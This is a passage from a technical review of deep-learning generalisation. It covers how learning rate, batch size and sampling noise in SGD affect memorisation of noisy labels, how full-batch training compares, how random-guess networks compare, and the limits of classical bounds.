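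With a single training example there is no sampling noise, so this limit comes from the learning rate alone. A larger learning rate does not always lead to a flatter solution. Liang and Montúfar showed that when the learning rate is close to the largest at which training converges from a given starting point, runs that start arbitrarily close to that point can end at solutions of every curvature below 2/ε.

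### Noisy labels with one input

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, applied the same stability condition to two-layer ReLU networks with a single input and squared-error loss. Such a network computes a function f made of straight pieces, and its complexity is how much the slope changes along the way. They proved that

$$\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{2}-\frac12+x_{\max}\sqrt{2L}$$

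where λ is the largest curvature of the loss, L is the training loss, and the inputs lie between −x_max and x_max. The left-hand side adds up the changes of slope, each multiplied by a weight g(x) that depends on how the training inputs are spread. At a stable solution λ is at most 2/ε, so λ/2 is at most 1/ε. At a perfect fit the last term is zero.

A function that fits noisy labels perfectly has to zigzag. Suppose there are 101 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1, and the labels alternate between +1 and −1. The slope has to switch between about +100 and −100, a change of 200 at nearly every input. The weight g is about 0.14 in the middle of the range and about 0.0002 at x = 0.9, and the weighted total of the slope changes is about 730. A perfect fit can therefore be stable only if the learning rate is below about 0.0014. With 201 inputs, the slope changes are twice as large and twice as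 many, so the limit falls to about 0.0003.

Qiao and colleagues proved the general version for evenly spaced inputs whose labels are pure Gaussian noise. With high probability, gradient descent cannot settle at a perfect fit unless the learning rate is of order 1/n² or smaller, however wide the network is. So in this setting, a fixed learning rate limits the network's capacity to fit noise. But the limit applies to any jagged function, even when the true relationship is jagged. In their experiments, larger learning rates gave functions with fewer kinks, and the error was lowest at an intermediate learning rate.

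They analysed full-batch gradient descent, so this result does not depend on sampling noise either. They note that the stability condition has a counterpart for SGD. The theorem describes where training can settle, but does not guarantee that training will reach a good solution.

The result also depends on the loss function. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows that with logistic loss, perfect fits can be arbitrarily flat. This is because the loss is nearly flat once the model is confident and correct. In the u·v model with a label of +1 and the loss log(1 + e^(−uv)), for example, the weights (3, 3) give a loss of about 0.0001 and a curvature of about 0.002, which satisfies the stability condition for any learning rate below about 950.

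In the paper's experiment with few data points, a network of 20 hidden units trained for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 1 overfitted heavily. With many data points and a random start, gradient descent will probably end at a function that does not fit every label, although flat solutions that fit every label still exist. Image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, the multi-class version of logistic loss, so the theorem on noisy labels does not cover most random-label experiments.

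### The limit weakens with more inputs

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, extended the analysis to networks with d inputs. They assumed that the training inputs are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. The weight g for a ReLU unit that switches on at a boundary a distance t from the centre is then proportional to (1 − t)^(d+2). Halfway to the edge, this factor is 0.125 with one input and about 0.0002 with ten. The stability condition therefore hardly restricts units that respond only to inputs near the edge, and in high dimensions most of the ball's volume is near the edge.

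Such units can have large weights without making the solution sharp, since each responds to few training examples. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering. They trained a network of 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy samples of a linear function with ten inputs. At a learning rate of 0.9, the curvature stayed near the stability limit of about 2.2, and each unit responded to at most 10% of the samples. The mean squared error against the true function was about 1.1, close to the variance of the noise, as expected if the network reproduced the noisy labels. With weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, the error was 0.055.

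They also proved that stable solutions generalise, but that with n samples and d inputs the worst-case generalisation gap shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). Halving that bound takes about 45 times as much data with ten inputs and more than 10¹⁵ times as much with 100. For solutions with a small norm, the known guarantee shrinks as n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. By this standard, weight decay constrains a network much more than a large learning rate does.

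The arrangement of the data matters as much as the number of inputs. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) showed that when all inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, networks can fit arbitrary labels perfectly and still meet the stability condition. A flat boundary can separate any point on a sphere from the others, so the network can memorise each example with a separate unit. Each of these units responds to only one of the n examples, so it affects only 1/n of the average loss and adds little curvature.

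When the inputs instead lie in a few m-dimensional balls within the larger space, the guarantee depends on m rather than on the dimension of the whole space. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues suggest this explains why real data are harder to overfit than random noise. Zhang and colleagues had seen this pattern earlier, when networks started to fit noise images sooner than photographs. The theory covers only two-layer networks with squared-error loss, so it is merely suggestive for image classifiers.

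### Better test accuracy after memorising

Batch size does not appear in these limits, and in principle it need not restrict what training can learn. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, proved that SGD with any batch size B can imitate any algorithm that learns from samples, if the computer rounds gradients to steps finer than 1/(8B). With steps of 0.001, this covers batches of up to 124 examples. Full-batch gradient descent on 50,000 examples can do the same if the steps are finer than 0.0000025. The proofs use specially designed networks, so the effect of batch size on ordinary networks is a question for experiments.

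In their work on the noise scale, Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels with random ones and trained a fully connected network with 256 hidden units for 1,000 epochs. Batch sizes ranged from 25 to 1,000 and learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1, with and without momentum. They counted a network as having memorised the training set once it reached 99.9% accuracy on the random labels. Among the networks that memorised it, those trained at a higher noise scale had better validation accuracy and lower loss curvature (the correlation between curvature and noise scale was −0.58).

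This is evidence about solution complexity. Every network in the comparison had fitted nearly all its random labels, so the experiment does not show that a higher noise scale reduces how many random labels a network can memorise. If anything, it shows that SGD can memorise them at a wide range of noise scales while also learning a rule of varying quality.

It also leaves open whether noise caused the improvement, because the total amount of training rose in proportion to the noise scale. Training on K examples for a fixed number of epochs gives a number of updates proportional to K/B. The learning rate times the number of updates, which measures how far training follows the gradient, is then proportional to Kε/B, as is the noise scale. Both differ by a factor of 800 between the two extremes of the grid. With 50,000 examples and 1,000 epochs, a batch size of 25 gives two million updates and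 a batch size of 1,000 gives 50,000.

One could separate the two explanations by training for more epochs at lower noise scales, so that noise scale multiplied by epochs was the same for every run. At the same learning rate, a run with a batch size of 1,000 would need 40 times as many epochs as one with a batch size of 25. Without such runs, it remains possible that the networks with more noise did better because they trained for longer after fitting the labels.

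Whether a run counts as memorising its data also depends on its length. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a fully connected network on MNIST with corrupted labels for 200 epochs, using Adam at a constant learning rate, and no run reached 99.9% training accuracy.

Test accuracy is also an unreliable sign of how much noise a network has memorised. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images, of which 1,400 were cars with random labels. The test accuracy of smaller or shallower networks eventually fell as they fitted the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best test accuracy after they had fitted all the cars. In further runs with different batch sizes, learning rates and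 optimisers, the networks still fitted all the random labels.

### Slowing the memorisation of wrong labels

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) studied the speed of memorisation in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*. They measured the trace of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of local curvature. The trace is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the network gives to a label drawn from its own predictions. They showed that SGD implicitly penalises this trace from the start of training, and that a large trace early on is associated with poor final generalisation.

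Adding the penalty to the loss explicitly improved generalisation significantly. The network learned all examples more slowly, but the slowdown was greater for those with noisy labels than for clean ones. If SGD's own penalty works in the same way, a higher noise scale should delay the memorisation of wrong labels. That would agree with Liu and Lu's suggestion that small batches weaken the early advantage that wrong labels have in full-batch training.

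Results with the explicit penalty are stronger evidence for what such a penalty can do than for what SGD does on its own, because the experimenter can make the penalty as strong as is useful. Learning wrong labels more slowly also doesn't mean that a network can fit fewer of them, since it may still fit them all if training continues.

### When batch size and learning rate grow together

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, measured how wide a network has to be to fit training sets of different sizes. They trained convolutional networks of eight widths on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The training sets had correct labels, random labels, or random pixels in place of every image. Training stopped when the network fitted every example or after 100 epochs.

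They trained each combination in two ways. One used a batch size of 108 and a learning rate of 0.01 throughout. The other raised both in proportion to the number of examples, up to a batch size of 1,728 and a learning rate of 0.16. The noise scale was about 0.00009 in every run, so if it alone determined how much a network memorises, both ways should give the same results.

On a plot of log width against the log of the number of examples, the boundary between fitting and failing to fit was roughly a straight line. A steeper slope means that the width has to grow faster as the number of examples increases.

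| Training data | Slope, fixed batch size and learning rate | Slope, both growing with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Random labels | 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.48 |
| Random pixels | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.54 to 0.93 |

A slope of 0.4 means that fitting twice as many examples requires a network about 1.3 times as wide. The parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width, so it grows by a factor of about 1.7. This is close to the finding by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues that the number of randomly labelled samples a network fits is roughly proportional to its parameter count.

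The two ways of training gave similar slopes for random labels. A network four times the base width also memorised the random labels at all five dataset sizes with both, and needed slightly fewer epochs with the fixed settings. So on the full dataset, a batch 16 times as large did not prevent this network from memorising random labels. This agrees with the comparison of SGD and full-batch gradient descent, which fitted about the same number of random labels.

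The results were different for random-pixel images. With batch size and learning rate fixed, the same network memorised them at all dataset sizes, and needed fewer epochs when there were more examples. When both settings grew with the data, it failed to memorise 12,500 or more images within 100 epochs. The noise scale stayed the same, so a change in it cannot explain the failure.

The number of updates is an obvious possible cause. With 50,000 examples, the fixed settings give about 463 updates per epoch and the larger batches about 29, or 46,300 against 2,900 over 100 epochs. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which was 16 times as high with the larger batches. Attri and Guth saw irregular training curves on random pixels and report that training can become unstable. Steps too large for the curvature would have that effect, as in the u·v example with a target of 3.

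Each combination had only one run, so chance may also account for some of the irregularity. Earlier results give another reason to doubt that the noise scale alone determines how much a network memorises. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that learning curves at the same noise scale stop matching when batch size and learning rate grow by a large factor, and sooner on smaller datasets. Testing whether these networks lack the capacity to fit random pixels with large batches would require training them for at least 16 times as many epochs and tuning the learning rate separately.

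Counting updates also helps explain Attri and Guth's finding that a network needs to see each randomly labelled example fewer times when there are more examples, even though one example's label gives no information about another's. With fixed settings, the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on n examples was about a + b/n. The constant a was 10.3 for correct labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while b was between 72,000 and 78,000 for all three.

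An epoch has n/108 updates, so the term b/n is about 700 updates for any dataset size. One possible interpretation is that training has a start-up phase of about 700 updates and then needs about 35 epochs on randomly labelled data. The start-up would take about 1.5 epochs with 50,000 examples and about 24 with 3,125, so the total number of epochs would fall as the dataset grows, even if no example helps the network memorise another. This would explain why b is nearly the same for three such different tasks, but Attri and Guth leave the mechanism open.

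Unlike these networks, many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and spread over the current batch, so changing the batch size changes what the network computes as well as the sampling noise. In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) trained five architectures on four image datasets with some labels flipped, and the networks with batch normalisation consistently fitted more of the flipped labels. If networks with batch normalisation memorise different amounts at different batch sizes, gradient noise may therefore not be the only cause.

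### Noise added to the labels

Sampling noise leaves the labels unchanged. In label-noise gradient descent, the experimenter flips a new random set of labels at every step. A network can memorise the fixed random labels that Zhang and colleagues used, but not flips that change at every step.

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, compared full-batch gradient descent with and without such flips. Their theoretical setting is a two-layer convolutional network with logistic loss. One part of each input contains a weak pattern that reveals the label, and the other part is random. All the original labels are correct, and memorising noise here means using the random part of an input to identify that input.

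They proved that ordinary gradient descent can make the training loss arbitrarily low by memorising the random parts, while the test error stays at 0.24 or more. With label flips, the training loss stays well above zero, but the test error becomes very small if the input dimension is much larger than the square of the number of samples.

If an example's label is flipped 10% of the time, its average loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when the network gives the original label a probability of 90%. This is why the training loss stays up. Greater confidence would raise the loss, so the flips stop the memorised part of the network's output from growing beyond a fixed level. The network still learns the weak pattern because all the examples share it, so the correct labels outweigh the few flipped ones at each step.

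Sampling noise vanishes when the network fits its training data perfectly, and SGD then stays at that solution if it is stable. Label flips keep the gradients from vanishing there, so they act against memorisation throughout training. Huang and colleagues trained a 16-layer convolutional network on part of CIFAR-10, adding noise to the fine detail of the images, and found that label flips improved test accuracy more when that noise was stronger. Their analysis used the full training set's loss for every update, so the benefit they proved comes from the flipped labels and is not evidence for an effect of small batches.

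## Is sampling noise needed for good generalisation?

Full-batch gradient descent can generalise about as well as SGD on CIFAR-10, so sampling noise is not essential. But it needs several changes to do so, and one of them copies the bias that theorists attribute to SGD. Other researchers doubt that the optimiser matters much, arguing that most weight settings that fit the training data already generalise well, so almost any way of finding one will work.

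### Matching SGD with the full batch

Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Their SGD baseline used batches of 128, momentum, weight decay, and random cropping and flipping of the images. It reached a validation accuracy of 95.70% after 300 epochs, or 117,000 updates. Full-batch gradient descent with the same settings made only 300 updates and reached 75.42%. In the full-batch runs, they computed batch normalisation over fixed blocks of images to avoid reintroducing randomness. They then closed the accuracy gap in stages.

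| Training method | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings as SGD | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training with a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty computed on batches of 32 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

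The gentler schedule raised the learning rate from 0 to 0.4 over the first 400 updates and then lowered it to 0.1. This helps because full-batch training runs close to the edge of stability, where the loss tends to spike. Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient with a norm above 0.25 to a norm of 0.25. At a learning rate of 0.4, a single gradient can then move the weights by at most 0.1, ignoring momentum.

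The gradient penalty is the squared norm of the gradient on each batch, a term that Smith and colleagues derived for SGD's average path. Geiping and colleagues divided the training set into fixed batches and added the penalty for all of them to every full-batch update. The derivation does not guarantee that this works at such large learning rates, and Smith and colleagues had expected the effect to break down for very large batches.

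Differentiating the penalty exactly would require products with the Hessian, so they estimated the derivative from two gradients. For example, if the loss is 1.5w², the gradient is 3w, which is 3 at w = 1. Moving w by 0.01 times the gradient takes it to 1.03, where the gradient is 3.09. The difference between the two gradients, divided by 0.01, is 9, which is exactly the derivative of half the squared gradient at w = 1.

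More updates and clipping closed 18.4 of the 20.3 percentage points between plain full-batch training and SGD. By then the training loss was similar to SGD's, so most of the gap came from poor optimisation. Closing the last 1.85 points, about 30% of the remaining errors, required the penalty. This division is not exact, because the penalty also made training stable over a wider range of learning rates. Without the penalty, doubling the learning rate slightly lowered accuracy.

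Adding the penalty to SGD changed its accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs, as we would expect if SGD already had the bias. This supports the modified loss as an explanation of how SGD helps and counts against the idea that the benefit depends on the randomness itself.

Random augmentation is another source of noise, so Geiping and colleagues repeated the comparison without it. The modified full-batch method reached 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD at its standard settings. Doubling SGD's learning rate raised its accuracy to 90.07%. Tuning this one setting thus improved SGD by almost six percentage points, while tuned SGD beat the full-batch method by less than one.

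To keep the benefit of augmentation without the randomness, they made ten fixed variants of every training image in advance and trained on all of them. On this larger set, the full-batch method reached 95.11% accuracy and SGD reached 95.20%. Full-batch training with more updates but without clipping or the penalty reached only 88.44%.

The method also worked for other networks. With the penalty computed on batches of 32, full-batch training slightly outperformed the SGD baseline on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. It fell half a point short on VGG-16, which needed looser clipping. SGD was not tuned separately for each network, so these results do not show that the full-batch method is better.

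Other runs suggest that SGD itself doesn't need fresh random batches. When SGD used the same batches in the same order in every epoch, accuracy was 95.25%, and the small drop in accuracy came from batch normalisation. With a type of normalisation that doesn't depend on the batch, reshuffling made no significant difference (94.55% with it and 94.44% without). Noise alone wasn't enough either. Adding random noise to the full-batch gradient lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, and multiplying the gradient by random noise raised it only to 79.25%.

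Full-batch gradient descent needed gradient clipping and more updates to match SGD's training loss, even on a dataset that the network can easily fit. This makes it more doubtful that the full-batch runs of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had finished training.

In language models too, large batches seem to do worse partly because of optimisation. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, increased the batch size 16-fold partway through training, which left the loss higher than in a run that kept small batches. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions removed between 35% and 59.5% of this gap in loss over the next 8% of training, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed it by at most 3%. Dang and colleagues explain that no single rule for raising the learning rate with the batch size suits both sharp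 and flat directions.

### Networks found by guessing

*Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) objected that research on flat minima had only compared good solutions with slightly better ones. The larger puzzle is why training so rarely ends at a bad solution, even though networks can represent many that fit the training data. One proposed answer, the volume hypothesis, is that good solutions take up far more of the weight space than bad ones. If so, a training method with no preference for good solutions would still usually find one.

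*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports evidence that the choice of optimiser is of secondary importance for generalisation. In its experiments, a 13-layer convolutional network generalised far better than a linear model when trained with each of 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free methods.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested the hypothesis more directly. Their "guess and check" method repeatedly draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 until the network classifies all the training examples correctly. The method uses no gradients and has no mechanism for selecting one perfect fit over another.

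The experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Such a network can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. But the randomly drawn networks that fitted the training images did much better than linear models, and about as well as networks trained by SGD with a similar loss.

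The training sets have to be small because a classifier that guesses at random fits 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 attempts and 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion. For larger sets, Chiang and colleagues used gradient-free searches that improve the weights by trial and error, and again found similar generalisation. They acknowledge that these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis, since such a search does not sample perfect fits evenly. Whether the hypothesis holds for large datasets remained open.

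The comparison at similar loss may also understate what SGD contributes, because it excludes any benefit of reaching a lower loss. Chiang and colleagues grouped networks by training loss, after rescaling each layer's weights so that a network could not lower its loss just by having larger weights. They explain that SGD would have done much better without this grouping, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

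Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison also depends on how SGD's weights are initialised. They used SGD and guessing to produce 2,000 LeNets each that fitted 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With a standard initialisation, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guessing's stayed about the same.

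Multiplying a layer of a ReLU network by a positive number multiplies all of its outputs by the same number and leaves the predicted classes unchanged, so the scale of the weights doesn't matter for guessing. It does affect SGD, because large initial weights produce large margins, where the logistic loss is nearly flat. Training then almost stops as soon as the network fits the data, even if its decision boundary is still very close to some training images.

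Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training images. Further training improved the test accuracy in almost every case. Good solutions must therefore take up only a small part of the set of perfect fits, at least in this setting, and SGD moves towards them even after it has fitted the data.

### Extra width and extra depth

Peleg and Hein compared guessing with SGD as they made networks wider or deeper, to separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the architecture. An effect that is the same for both methods probably comes from the architecture, whereas one that appears only with SGD comes from the optimiser. They used LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with at most 32 training images. For each training-set size and method, they produced 100 networks that fitted the data and repeated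 this with four different training sets.

Widening the networks improved the test accuracy of SGD but hardly changed that of guessing. The chance that a random network fitted the training data stayed about the same. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD, which found solutions with larger margins in wider networks. Even the narrowest network had good test accuracy after training on 400 images, so weights that generalise well existed for it, but SGD did not find them with only a few dozen images.

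Adding layers, by contrast, always made guessing do worse, and SGD either did worse or stayed about the same. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the data. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture, but do not claim that depth is harmful in general. Deeper networks often generalise very well with enough data, but guessing is too slow to test whether random ones would too.

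Chiang and colleagues found that guessing improved with width. Peleg and Hein traced this to how that study rescaled the loss, which made losses incomparable between networks of different widths. When they rescaled the loss by how steeply the network's output can change with its input, test accuracy at a given loss fell with width. They based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which doesn't depend on how the loss is rescaled.

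Peleg and Hein's experiments are good evidence against the claim that the optimiser hardly matters, but they do not show that sampling noise matters. They compared random guessing with SGD on batches of two images and did not include full-batch gradient descent, so the preference for large margins could come from gradient descent in general. On linearly separable data, for instance, full-batch gradient descent with logistic loss converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin.

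### SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made a similar comparison without having to guess weights until the data fit. They defined a function by the labels it gives to the training and test images, so two networks that agree on all of these images count as the same function. P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. If we keep only the networks that fit the training set S, the probability of each remaining function is

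$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g\ \text{fits}\ S}P(g)}$$

This is the Bayesian posterior, which is also the distribution that guess and check would produce given unlimited time. Suppose only three functions fit the training set, and random networks compute them with probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 0.001%. Guess and check would then return the first about 91% of the time, the second 9% of the time and the third less than 0.1% of the time. It returns some perfect fits more often than others only because random weights produce those functions more often.

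To find the corresponding probabilities for SGD, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, each from a different random start, and counted how often training produced each function. They stopped each run after the first epoch in which the network fitted every training example, except in some experiments that tested longer training. The tasks all had two classes and used datasets such as MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and film reviews. The researchers estimated the Bayesian probabilities with Gaussian processes, which describe random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide.

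The two sets of probabilities were closely correlated for several architectures and for variants of SGD such as Adam. The Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit the training set varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most probable functions were simple and had low test error. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main source of the preference for functions that generalise. Batch size, learning rate and choice of optimiser had smaller effects, and changing the learning rate could compensate for a change in batch size.

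The method can only compare functions that appear in the sample, and a function that SGD finds less than once in a million runs will probably never appear. The agreement is therefore shown only for common outcomes, which are the ones that matter for explaining typical performance. Peleg and Hein object that the infinite-width approximation does not apply to practical networks.

Stopping at the first perfect fit may also make SGD look more like random sampling. After one epoch, Peleg and Hein's SGD networks had rescaled losses similar to those of guessed networks, and the methods differed greatly only after further training. This could explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, though their training sets and networks also differed.

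Even if Mingard and colleagues are right about the main cause, the smaller effects can matter in practice. An improvement from 93.85% to 95.68% on CIFAR-10 is small compared with the difference between a trained network and random guessing, but it is the kind of improvement researchers usually mean when they discuss SGD's implicit regularisation.

### Why random networks can generalise

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that randomly chosen networks generalise when a much smaller network can explain the data. They considered ReLU networks with D layers of W units, with all weights between −M and M, and chose one uniformly at random from all those that fit the n training examples to within a small tolerance. The true function is one that a network with d layers of w units can compute to within half that tolerance. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random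 network is wrong by more than the tolerance is then at most of order

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs.

The proof counts the ways to embed the small network in the large one. In each layer, w units copy the small network and the other W − w units stay switched off, which requires large negative biases and small incoming weights from the active units. The weights leaving the switched-off units can take any value, because these units output zero. So only about (w + 1)WD of the roughly W²D weights and biases have to lie in narrow ranges.

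Bad networks that still fit the samples become rare as the number of samples grows. If a network is wrong on a share t of inputs, the probability that it fits n random examples is at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−tn). Randomly sampling weights until the network fits the examples therefore probably gives a good network once this bound is much smaller than the share of the weight space taken up by copies of the small network.

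Suppose w = 5, W = 1,000 and D = 10, and each restricted weight must lie within a thousandth of its full range. About 60,000 weights are restricted, so the copies take up a share of roughly e^(−414,000). An error rate of 10% then requires about 4.1 million samples, which is less than half the number of weights in the large network but far more than the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. If all nine million weights between the hidden layers had to be in narrow ranges, more than 600 million samples would be required by the same argument.

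The theorem shows that simple functions can dominate even if the optimiser does not favour them. It doesn't explain why wider networks generalise better, since the bound increases in proportion to the width. Madhow and Wang call random selection an unrealistic way to train, but chose it to isolate the effect of the architecture.

They extended the result to training sets with m wrong labels, which the random network must also fit. The bound then grows by a term of order Wm/n, again ignoring logarithmic factors and the depth of the small network. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the network is 100 units wide, this term is about 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. For narrower networks or fewer wrong labels, the bound shows that memorising some noise need not prevent generalisation, even when the method of choosing weights has no preference for simple functions.

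Random sampling does not always generalise, and it provably does worse than gradient descent in matrix factorisation. Sampling generalises worse as the matrices become wider and better as the number of matrices in the product grows. For example, if a 2 by 2 matrix has rank 1 and every entry except the bottom right one is known to be 1, the missing entry must also be 1.

Guess and check draws random factors and keeps their product if the three known entries are close to 1. If the factors are a column and a row, the product has rank 1 and the missing entry is also close to 1. For wide factors with independent, centred Gaussian weights, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, so the four entries behave like independent Gaussian variables. The known entries then carry almost no information about the missing one, and the guesses for it average about zero. Gradient descent from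 very small initial weights gives a matrix of nearly rank 1 even when the factors are wide, so it makes the missing entry close to 1.

Depth helps because a product of many random matrices tends to have one singular value much larger than the rest, which makes it nearly rank 1. Peleg and Hein found the opposite for networks, where depth made random sampling perform worse. The two results are compatible because the best architecture for random sampling depends on the data. Depth favours low rank, which helps only if the missing entries follow a low-rank pattern.

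### When sampling noise helps

Sampling noise may help in some training regimes and hurt in others. In *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) trained fully connected and convolutional networks on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied the noise scale, the size of the training set and a factor that multiplies the network's output. When this factor is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, and the network is almost linear in its weights, a regime called lazy training. When the factor is small, the weights change considerably and the network learns features of the data.

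The experiments used the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once the network classifies every example correctly by a set margin. Training stops at that point, so no run could do worse just because it had too few updates. With a fixed number of epochs, runs with more noise would also receive more training. Earlier tests showed that only the ratio of learning rate to batch size mattered at small batch sizes, so the experiments kept the batch size fixed and changed the noise scale through the learning rate.

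With 1,024 training examples, test error was lowest in networks that learned features, when the noise scale was a fixed fraction of the largest at which training converged. In lazy training, the effect of noise depended on the network and data. For the fully connected network on MNIST, increasing the noise first made test error slightly worse and then improved it, with the lowest error just before training became unstable. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, more noise only raised test error, although with larger training sets noise started to help near the point of instability.

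This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether SGD's noise is useful. It also contradicts a simple theory in which more noise has the same effect as smaller initial weights. Both changes take a network out of lazy training, but they had opposite effects on the convolutional network's test error on CIFAR-10.

Noise started to change the trained network at a lower noise scale when the training set was larger. In lazy training, this threshold fell roughly as 1/√n for n examples, so 100 times as much data lowered it to about a tenth. For networks that learned features, it fell as 1/n^b, with b between 0.5 and 0.9 depending on the architecture and data.

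Sclocchi and colleagues explain this by the late stage of training, when the network has to fit the last few examples. Suppose a linear classifier has one useful weight r, and noise has added weights in irrelevant directions that change its output by up to 0.1. Then r must exceed 10 to guarantee that an example 0.01 from the true boundary is classified correctly. In a training set ten times as large, the closest example might lie only 0.001 from the boundary, so r would have to exceed 100. More noise and more data therefore both make the weights grow further before training can stop. This growth changes the final network most when it would otherwise have stayed in lazy training.

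They measured training time as the learning rate times the number of updates, and found that it grew in proportion to the noise scale and to about n^1.3. Since the noise scale is the learning rate divided by the batch size, the learning rate cancels out and the number of updates is proportional to n^1.3 divided by the batch size. The number of epochs is then proportional to n^0.3 and doesn't depend on the noise scale, so a training set ten times as large needs about twice as many passes to fit. The formula holds only for noise scales between the one at which noise starts to matter and the one at which training diverges.

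The effect of sampling noise depends on the size of the training set, which is another reason for caution about the guess-and-check studies. If the 1/√n rule held down to 16 examples, the noise scale would have to be about 56 times as high as with 50,000 examples to affect the trained network. An experiment with a few dozen images could therefore miss an effect that is substantial on a full dataset.

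## Is the ability to fit data linked to generalisation?

The classical view is that a model able to fit more labellings will generalise worse. Other researchers think fitting ability alone is a poor guide to performance on new data. Supporters of PAC-Bayes theory, a family of generalisation bounds from the 1990s, consider how much more easily a network fits real labels than random ones. Part of the dispute is over what "ability to fit" means, because the classical theory concerns class capacity, while Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured fitting capacity.

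### The classical bounds and their limits

Besides Rademacher complexity, the classical theory uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of functions can label in every possible way. Functions that switch from −1 to +1 at some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1. If the dimension is d and there are n training samples, the generalisation gap is at most about √(d log n / n), ignoring constants. With 50,000 samples, this bound is 0.015 for d = 1 and passes 1 at about d = 4,600. A network that can produce every two-class labelling of 50,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so the bound guarantees nothing.

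One possible fix is to count only the functions that training reaches. For example, if SGD keeps the weights close to their starting values, a bound for networks with such weights might be informative. Many researchers derived such bounds after Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that several of these bounds get worse as the training set grows.

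"Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning" (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) describes five-layer networks trained on MNIST with a batch size of 1, until each network classified 99% of its training images correctly by a fixed margin. With ten times as much data, the test error fell to about 37% of its previous value, but the generalisation bounds rose almost fivefold because the weights moved farther from their starting values with more examples to fit. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

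Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some settings no choice of a smaller set of functions helps. All these bounds rely on uniform convergence, which requires the training error to be close to the true error for every function in the set at once, on nearly every training set. Their simplest counterexample is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part, which determines the label, and a noise part of D random numbers, where D is much larger than the number of training examples m. Training starts with the weights at zero and adds each input, multiplied by its label, to them.

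For a new example, the signal part contributes 4 to the output in the direction of the correct label. The noise part contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D). With 1,000 training examples and a million noise dimensions, this is about 1, so the classifier is wrong on about 0.004% of new examples. For a training example, the noise part adds another 32 in the correct direction, because the weights contain that example's own noise. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example while keeping the labels changes the 32 to −32 and the total to −28, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong.

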